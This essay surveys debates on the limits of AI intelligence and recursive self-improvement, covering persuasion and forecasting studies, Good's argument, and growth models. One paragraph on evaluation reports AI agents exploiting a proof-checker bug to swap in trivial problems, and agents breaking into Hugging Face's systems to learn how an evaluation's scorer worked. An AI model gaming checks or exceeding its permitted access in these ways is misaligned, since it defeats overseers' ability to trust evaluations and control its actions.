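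On the other side, *Limits to Learning* points out that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes have reached similar levels of intelligence despite being on very different branches of the tree of life. This could mean that intelligence runs into a barrier. The essay then asks whether humans really got past it, drawing on Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which credits much of human success to culture. For example, nobody invents a kayak alone, because each generation learns the design from the one before and improves it a little.

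The similarity between these animals is weak evidence of a barrier to intelligence in general. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400, yet ravens match apes on some tests of planning. If 15 grams is enough, then 400 grams of similarly compact tissue might do much more than a chimpanzee's brain does. Henrich's explanation also allows for machines to go well beyond people, because systems that share what they learn more quickly than people do could build up a culture faster.

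People also differ greatly, even though their brains are much alike. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that the worst human chess players may play about as badly as possible. He also points out that the brain does very complicated calculations whenever a person catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Much of the brain's power is evidently unavailable for tasks that evolution didn't prepare it for.

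Practice explains a lot of the difference between a beginner and a grandmaster, so variation among people doesn't show how much better than the best person a machine could be. Chess engines provide direct evidence, but only for chess. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala addresses the wider question using research on two parts of human expertise, recognising patterns and simulating what might happen next. He concludes that prediction has real limits, but that AI could still become substantially better than people at both.

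A short life limits expertise too. A doctor may see only three cases of a rare disease in a career, which is too few to learn which early symptoms matter. An AI that learned from the records of a thousand such doctors would have 3,000 cases. It could become much better than the doctors at diagnosing the disease, even if it learned no more from each case than they did.

### Six advantages of digital minds

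Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital systems have over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. Chollet argues that people can get most of the same benefits from tools, so the right-hand column shows the closest thing people can do.

| Advantage | What it allows | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Searching a text by computer |
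| Processing speed | Thinking faster, or along many lines at once | Taking longer, or working in a team |
| Memory | Keeping far more in mind and memorising much of the internet | Notes and databases |
| Independence from hardware | Moving to a better computer, perhaps while running | None |
| Exact copying | Duplicating a system with all its experience, or restoring a backup | Training an apprentice for years |
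| Sharing of experience | Passing on complete records, or even the changes that learning made to a network | Talking and writing |

Chollet's reply works well for storage and search but less well for copying, because a notebook can't turn one experienced surgeon into a thousand. Genewein and colleagues also think AI culture could eventually develop much faster than human culture, since people have to compress what they know into words and listeners have to reconstruct it.

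Sharing has limits even for machines. Genewein and colleagues note that a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make good ones, because it doesn't always show what would have happened if the person had acted differently. They also note that digital systems might use more energy than analogue computing, which brains partly rely on. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can transmit everything may have less need to work out what matters. Towell similarly argues that our small working memory forces us to generalise, so a larger one might not be better in every respect.

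The cost of computing determines how many copies anyone can run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. If that continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They warn that more advanced systems might need far more computing, which would offset some of the savings.

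### Is a faster mind more intelligent?

Hutter separates speed from intelligence by imagining a virtual world with intelligent inhabitants. If its computers run the inhabitants and their surroundings twice as fast, the inhabitants don't notice any change or make better decisions. If only the inhabitants speed up, they have longer to think about each thing they see. Their decisions should improve, but perhaps only up to a point, because they have no more information than before. If only the surroundings speed up, the inhabitants get more information for each decision but less time to think about it.

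Hutter also asks whether a program is more intelligent than one that gives exactly the same answers more slowly. Most people would probably say no. A dog that thought a thousand times faster would still be a dog, and Hutter says we are more intelligent than dogs, not merely faster.

He suggests that if intelligence has an upper limit and people aren't far below it, we could record a society of superintelligences, play the recording in slow motion and follow what happened. He thinks we probably aren't that close and sees no good argument that we are, but says he can't rule it out.

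To apply the slow-motion idea when a machine beats people, we can ask whether they would do as well with more time, more helpers and the same information. If so, the machine's advantage is speed and effort. If they would still lose, it has better ideas or better judgement. AlphaGo Zero had both advantages. Its strongest network played far worse without search, so much of its lead came from examining huge numbers of positions. But grandmasters who studied the chess games of its successor, AlphaZero, found ideas that were new to them, and those came from better judgement.

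Extra copies can solve problems that a single copy would probably fail to solve, but only if each copy has some chance of success and there is a way to recognise a correct answer. Suppose one attempt at a proof has a 1 per cent chance of success. With 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent, and a proof checker can find a valid one. Without a checker, nobody knows which of the 500 to trust. If a single attempt has no chance of success, making 500 doesn't help. Hutter doubts that larger groups generally make more intelligent decisions, though he thinks a society might count as more intelligent than its members, as an ant colony seems to be.

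Genewein and colleagues judge an artificial superintelligence by whether it outperforms large groups of experts, and they count millions of copies working together as one system. They also expect it to finish the same work at least 10 times faster. A system could therefore qualify through its speed, memory and number of copies, even if each copy reasoned no better than a very good scientist. Chollet could agree that such a system is possible and still say it is hardly more intelligent than people.

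### Persuasion

Persuasion is one of the two tasks for which Narayanan and Kapoor made a definite prediction. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

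The donation result matters more because people had to give money, not just change an answer on a questionnaire. It also shows that the canvassers were far below the limit for this task. A machine raised nearly three times as much as they did, which would have been impossible if the best possible persuader could raise only 10 per cent more than a professional.

It doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, though, because their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Someone who gives to a good charity has less money but may be glad to have given it. Talking people into giving their savings to a fraudster would be a much closer test, but no ethics committee would allow it.

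An earlier study suggests that the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it presents. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts and evidence. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more effective, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

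Much of this advantage seems to come from speed. A language model can produce a dozen relevant claims in seconds, while a human debater has to remember them or look them up. Researchers could measure how much speed matters by giving human debaters the same facts as the AI and unlimited time to write each reply. If the AI still won, it would probably be choosing better arguments or judging its listener better. Inventing facts is a different kind of advantage, which an honest debater chooses not to use.

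### Forecasting tournaments

AI has improved quickly at forecasting, but the published results from 2025 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction better than the persuasion results do. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, entrants estimated the probabilities of about 60 events. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants. No AI had placed that high before, but the best human forecasters still did better.

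Some of its success probably came from effort rather than judgement. Metaculus averages a forecaster's accuracy over the whole time a question is open, so entrants gain by updating their forecasts whenever there is news. A program can reconsider 60 questions every day, while a person with a job and a family may leave a forecast unchanged for weeks and lose points as a result.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters. In October 2025 the superforecasters still led, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model. The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, so these scores don't show how the best systems compare with superforecasters today.

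Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right if AI matches human forecasters, since they predict that machines will stop at about the level of trained people. A steadily growing AI lead would be evidence against them, especially if it were over teams of superforecasters with the same news and software. If AI had an error score of 0.04 on questions where such teams scored 0.08, at least half of the teams' error would have been avoidable.

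### Predicting how lives turn out

On some tasks, neither more effort nor better methods have so far improved results much. In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues invited researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15 for children in more than 4,000 American families, including their school grades and whether their family had been evicted. The 160 teams had thousands of facts about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine.

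The researchers scored each prediction by how much it reduced the squared error compared with guessing the average for everyone. The best entries reduced it by about 20 per cent for grades and material hardship, but only about 5 per cent for the other four outcomes. A simple model using four facts about each family, which experts had chosen in advance, did almost as well as the most complicated methods.

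This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and it contrasts with protein folding, where better methods made an enormous difference. But the teams used the machine learning of several years ago and had data on only a few thousand families. The surveys may also have missed what mattered most, such as a neighbour who helped with homework every evening. With the same data, a more intelligent system might have done only slightly better, and it could have lost to a less intelligent one that knew about the neighbour.

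## Could self-improvement raise intelligence without limit?

People still direct most of the research behind today's AI systems. But an AI that was good enough at AI research could build a better AI, which could then build an even better one. If this continued, machines might rise far above the human level with little further help from people. How far and how fast they rose would depend on how much each round improved the AI and how long it took.

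### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good described this process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would be far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
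4. **Each of those machines could design a better one in turn, and so on (assumed).**
5. There would therefore be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good doesn't state the fourth step, but Ord points out that it is implicit in the argument. Even if that step is true, an explosion doesn't have to follow. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100, the next has 150, and each later improvement is half as large as the one before. The third machine has 175 and the fourth 187.5. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 200. Good's conclusion also requires that the improvements don't shrink too quickly.

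The third step has a smaller gap, because Good compares the machine with individual people, but a large organisation would probably have built it. A machine that was a better designer than any one person might still be a worse designer than the thousands of people who built it together, at least until it could run thousands of copies of itself.

### Chollet's and Thorstad's objections

In his 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, Chollet used the "no free lunch" theorem and also argued that no human brain has ever designed a mind more intelligent than itself, although billions of people have lived. He thought most human ability comes from the tools and knowledge that surround people, so a better brain alone would achieve little. He also argued that science already improves itself, because scientists work with computers and instruments that earlier science made possible, yet its progress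 has stayed roughly linear while the resources going into it have grown exponentially.

The point about single brains proves little, because no single brain has designed an airliner either. AI companies employ large teams, and an AI could use the same tools and libraries they do. Science is a better comparison, but discoveries in physics don't give physicists better brains. A discovery in AI can produce a better AI researcher, and this link matters most to Good's argument. Science still gives us good reason to expect obstacles, since an AI researcher would also have to wait for experiments and run out of easy discoveries.

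The philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes a more detailed objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He is willing to assume that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times greater than ours.

Even exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Many people who expect an explosion assume faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks claims like this need very strong evidence, and that a period of fast growth isn't strong enough because fast growth often slows down. A well-known model from 1960 predicted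 an infinite human population by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady pace from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies put far more people and money into them. Research productivity in chips fell by a factor of 18 over that period.

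Genewein and colleagues accept that AI research will probably get harder too, but argue that a company can add AI researchers much faster than a university can train human ones. They estimate that computing costs are falling fourfold a year. If that continues, the same budget would pay for 18 times as many AI researchers after about two years, whereas the chip industry took four decades to make up for an 18-fold fall in productivity. This is a strong reply for the part of research that consists of thinking, but a weaker one for experiments, which could stay expensive even if AI researchers become cheap.

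Thorstad also objects to treating better hardware as greater intelligence. He mentions the claim that AI's intelligence has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, and asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for that to be true. According to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper, he argues that the last fifty years of hardware improvements have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. That is plausible, but whether the gains are diminishing depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, as it does with chess ratings.

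### The growth equation

Economists often use a simple equation for growth that feeds on itself:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*ʳ

*A* is the AI's ability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is improving, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *r* describes how strongly ability affects the rate of improvement. When ability doubles, the rate of improvement stays the same if *r* is 0, doubles if *r* is 1 and quadruples if *r* is 2.

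The table shows what happens to an AI that starts with an ability of 1, if *k* is 1 and time is in years.

| *r* | Kind of growth | After 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than linear | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0 | Linear | 1.5 | 1.9 | 6 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.6 | 2.1 | 12 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.6 | 2.5 | 148 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2 | 10 | Infinite after 1 year |

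On all of these curves, ability eventually passes any level we choose, even with *r* at −1, where it may take an extremely long time. Diminishing returns of this kind would prevent an explosion, but they wouldn't set a limit on intelligence.

The equation also helps to show when harder research would prevent an explosion. Ord starts from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

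Here *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

Now suppose AI systems do the research and *A* measures how efficiently their software uses computers. Doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the total exponent becomes:

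*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

If *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.5, *r* is 0.5 with a fixed human team and 1.3 with AI researchers. Ideas are equally hard to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate. If *β* were 1, *r* would be 0.8 even with AI researchers, and progress would be slower than exponential. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. He would also need to show that the difficulty increases faster than the amount of AI labour.

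A similar argument applies to whole economies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* describes Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's finding that hyperbolic economic growth is possible even with declining research productivity. The article objects that this result requires very large assumptions, including that the spread of new knowledge can fully offset diminishing returns to adding more machines and other inputs.

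Ord notes that models of this kind describe an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of AI labour, rather than in intelligence. They could predict a billion AI researchers who are each no more intelligent than a good human researcher. He thinks the models may understate what is possible, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but nobody has a good model of that.

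### Growth that never reaches infinity

In the power equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a definite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Let *f*(*A*) be any rule that gives the rate of improvement at each level of ability. Gaining a small amount of ability, d*A*, takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the total time needed to reach infinity is:

*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from the starting ability to infinity

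If this integral is finite, ability becomes infinite at time *t*\*. If it isn't, ability may grow forever but is finite at any given time. The rate *f*(*A*) also has to stay above zero, because otherwise growth stops.

If *f*(*A*) = *A*² and *A* starts at 1, ability becomes infinite after one year, because the integral of 1/*A*² from 1 to infinity is 1. The first doubling takes half a year, the next a quarter, the one after that an eighth, and so on, which adds up to one year.

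If *f*(*A*) = *A* ln *A*, an AI that starts at an ability of 1 never improves, because ln 1 is 0. An AI that starts at *e* (about 2.7) reaches an ability of *A* in time ln(ln *A*), which rises very slowly as *A* grows but has no upper limit.

| Years | Exponential growth, *f*(*A*) = *A* | *f*(*A*) = *A* ln *A* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 55 | 530 million |

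Under the second rule, the AI squares its ability about every eight months. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the AI's ability is always finite and can always improve.

Such a rule could arise if AI researchers use one another's findings, so that each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, *A*. Their total contribution is then proportional to *A* ln *A*. Ord thinks this is possible but fragile, since any increase in duplicated work or in the difficulty of finding ideas could slow the growth.

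His distinction matters to anyone watching for an explosion. If AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but ability would never become infinite if the pattern continued. Measurements over a limited period cannot settle what happens later, because the integral depends on the rate of improvement at every level of ability, including levels no AI has reached.

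Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects ability to become literally infinite, except on measures where infinity only means perfect reliability. In his view, the equation must stop matching reality before *t*\*.

### Why generation time matters

These equations assume that an AI improves continuously and puts each small gain to use immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time.

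He illustrates its importance with a model that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose AI researchers design faster computers, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then run on the new computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total is:

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 48 months

Endlessly many rounds fit into four years, and at the end of them the computers would be infinitely fast.

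The computers' speed never becomes infinite if a round can't take less than, say, a month. The first five rounds still take 46.5 months, but every later round takes a month. After four years the computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then doubles every month, which is extraordinarily fast but still exponential growth.

In Ord's model, an AI reaches infinite ability in finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains don't. If every generation takes at least a month, at most 48 fit into four years, and 48 finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each one is. But if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, even adding 1 to ability in each generation is enough to reach infinity.

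Even if the rounds of self-improvement shrink towards zero length, infinitely many of them may not fit into a finite time. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so the system never completes infinitely many.

Some AI feedback loops already take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. But an AI that improves only its scaffold, and not the underlying model, will probably run out of improvements quickly. Better pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text, takes months to develop, and Ord expects that replacing today's most advanced method of making chips would take decades. He thinks AI could shorten all of these loops a lot, but that each would eventually reach a minimum length. This is a persuasive reason to doubt infinite growth, but growth could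 still be very fast. If AI made research ten times faster and never sped it up further, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

### How an explosion could end

Ord finds it plausible that AI ability would grow in four stages. At first, it grows exponentially as human researchers improve AI. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the time needed to produce each new generation, so growth becomes faster than exponential. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster than in the first stage. Finally, improvements become harder to find or the system becomes too complicated to improve, and ability levels off.

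The simplest equation for the last part is the logistic one:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*

*K* is the level of the plateau. If *K* is 1,000, growth at an ability of 10 is 99 per cent as fast as it would be without the plateau. At 500 it is half as fast, and at 1,000 it stops. Early measurements are therefore of very little help in locating the plateau, because a curve that levels off at 1,000 looks almost the same at the start as one that levels off at a million.

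Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could cause the plateau.

| What sets the ceiling | Why growth could stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even the best possible reasoner needs experiments and can't win a game that is unfairly stacked against it |
| Available resources | The best software and hardware can only do so much with the energy and matter within reach |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
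| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible program |
| Training data | Some knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on circumstances that the data leave out |
| The first AI in the series | Its own shortcomings may stop the process early |

Only the first of these is a limit on intelligence itself. Ord points out that an intelligence explosion might stop long before the AI is perfectly rational or knows everything, although people who discuss explosions sometimes assume it would get that far. Explosions that began with different kinds of AI could also end at different levels.

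Genewein and colleagues describe AlphaZero's self-play as a kind of self-improvement in which each version of a system produces training data for the next while the design stays the same. An AI that could also redesign its own network and search might have kept improving after AlphaZero levelled off. Genewein and colleagues also consider improvement through cooperation, in which AI systems specialise, work more efficiently and use the resources they save to support more systems.

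### What could slow AI down before it reaches a ceiling?

The DeepMind report also lists obstacles that might delay progress or stop it for years. They include harder research, the problem of evaluating superhuman work, and the five listed here.

| Obstacle | How it could slow AI | What could overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good training data | Data from simulations, self-play and AI's own work |
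| Money and natural resources | Investment, chips or energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Current methods | Large neural networks turn out not to be enough for AGI | New methods, which AI may help to find |
| Abstraction | AI that learns from human concepts can't form new ones | Groups of AI systems, or AI that learns directly from the world |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead governments to restrict AI | Competition between companies and countries |

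Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's co-authors, proposed the obstacle of abstraction. He suspects that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but not discover basic ones such as force. The report gives the example of a model trained on an enormous amount of text about pre-Newtonian science, which seems very unlikely to work out general relativity. AlphaZero is partial evidence against a general barrier, because it formed ideas about chess that were new to grandmasters. But it learned by playing chess rather than reading about it, and Lerchner thinks AI would need roughly that kind of learning.

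Genewein and colleagues expect the increasing difficulty of research to be only a minor obstacle if AI systems become useful researchers, because companies could run hundreds of thousands of them. They are more worried about evaluation. An AI trying to build a more intelligent AI needs some way to tell whether it has succeeded, and general intelligence has no clear test of success like checkmate in chess. People also find it hard to judge work that is better than they could do themselves.

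Even a fairly good test can fail if AI produces ideas quickly enough. Suppose an AI tries 1,000 changes to its own design, of which 10 are real improvements. All 10 pass a test, but so do 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50. Only about one in six of the changes that pass is an improvement. If some of the others do harm that the test can't detect, the AI could get worse while its scores rise.

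A system under strong pressure to score well may also learn to exploit the test. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which AI agents tried to prove difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly to other agents. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they could not stop the others. Genewein and colleagues also cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

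In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical solution, the Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what the machine can prove, so it may miss changes that would have helped. More practical tests also have drawbacks. Contests between AI systems can produce endless new tests, but only of the skills that the contests require. Scientific progress is a much broader test, but its results arrive slowly, and each round of self-improvement would take years if it had to wait for them.

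### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether AI's contribution to AI research is large enough for progress to keep accelerating without any additional people or computing power. In their model, this happens if:

return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

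They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI software have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimate the effect of efficiency on ability at 6.5. The effect of ability on research therefore has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher on the index has to increase research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

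Nobody has measured this effect directly, so the researchers make a rough estimate. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points means that each point raises productivity by about 9 per cent. For each point to raise it by 15 per cent, the total gain would have had to be roughly tenfold.

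The real effect is probably below 9 per cent. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that would be 2 to 4 per cent per point. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so making engineers four times as productive doesn't make research four times as fast.

But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency is growing tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent implied by the engineers' survey. However, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing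 used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation shows what researchers need to measure, but it is too rough to rule out self-sustaining acceleration.

The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to be growing. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the 2025 models. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. The latest models generally do better than people who spend 8 to 40 hours on the same optimisation problems, but they still fail most complex debugging problems.

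*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why the speed of progress alone is a poor guide. It proposes a number, similar to the reproduction number of a disease, that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the number is 0.5, an improvement leads to another half as large in the next generation, then a quarter as large, and the effect dies out. Above 1, the effects grow with each generation. AI could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, because the first few rounds might add little. Progress could also be very fast with the number below 1 if, for example, companies were spending much more on computers.

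Computing power could stop the feedback even if AI did all the research. Some improvements to algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with this formula, where *T* is the computing power used for training and *A* is the quality of the algorithms:

ability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 2 to 10 increases ability from 20 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until someone builds larger computers. Local opposition can delay construction, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

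AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two stages of training each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve the remaining stage.

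They think acceleration is more likely in the near term for tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than for work in general. AI could then get better quickly at raising its own benchmark scores and proving theorems, but slowly at less well-defined work. This gap might not last long, because an AI trying to raise its score might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.
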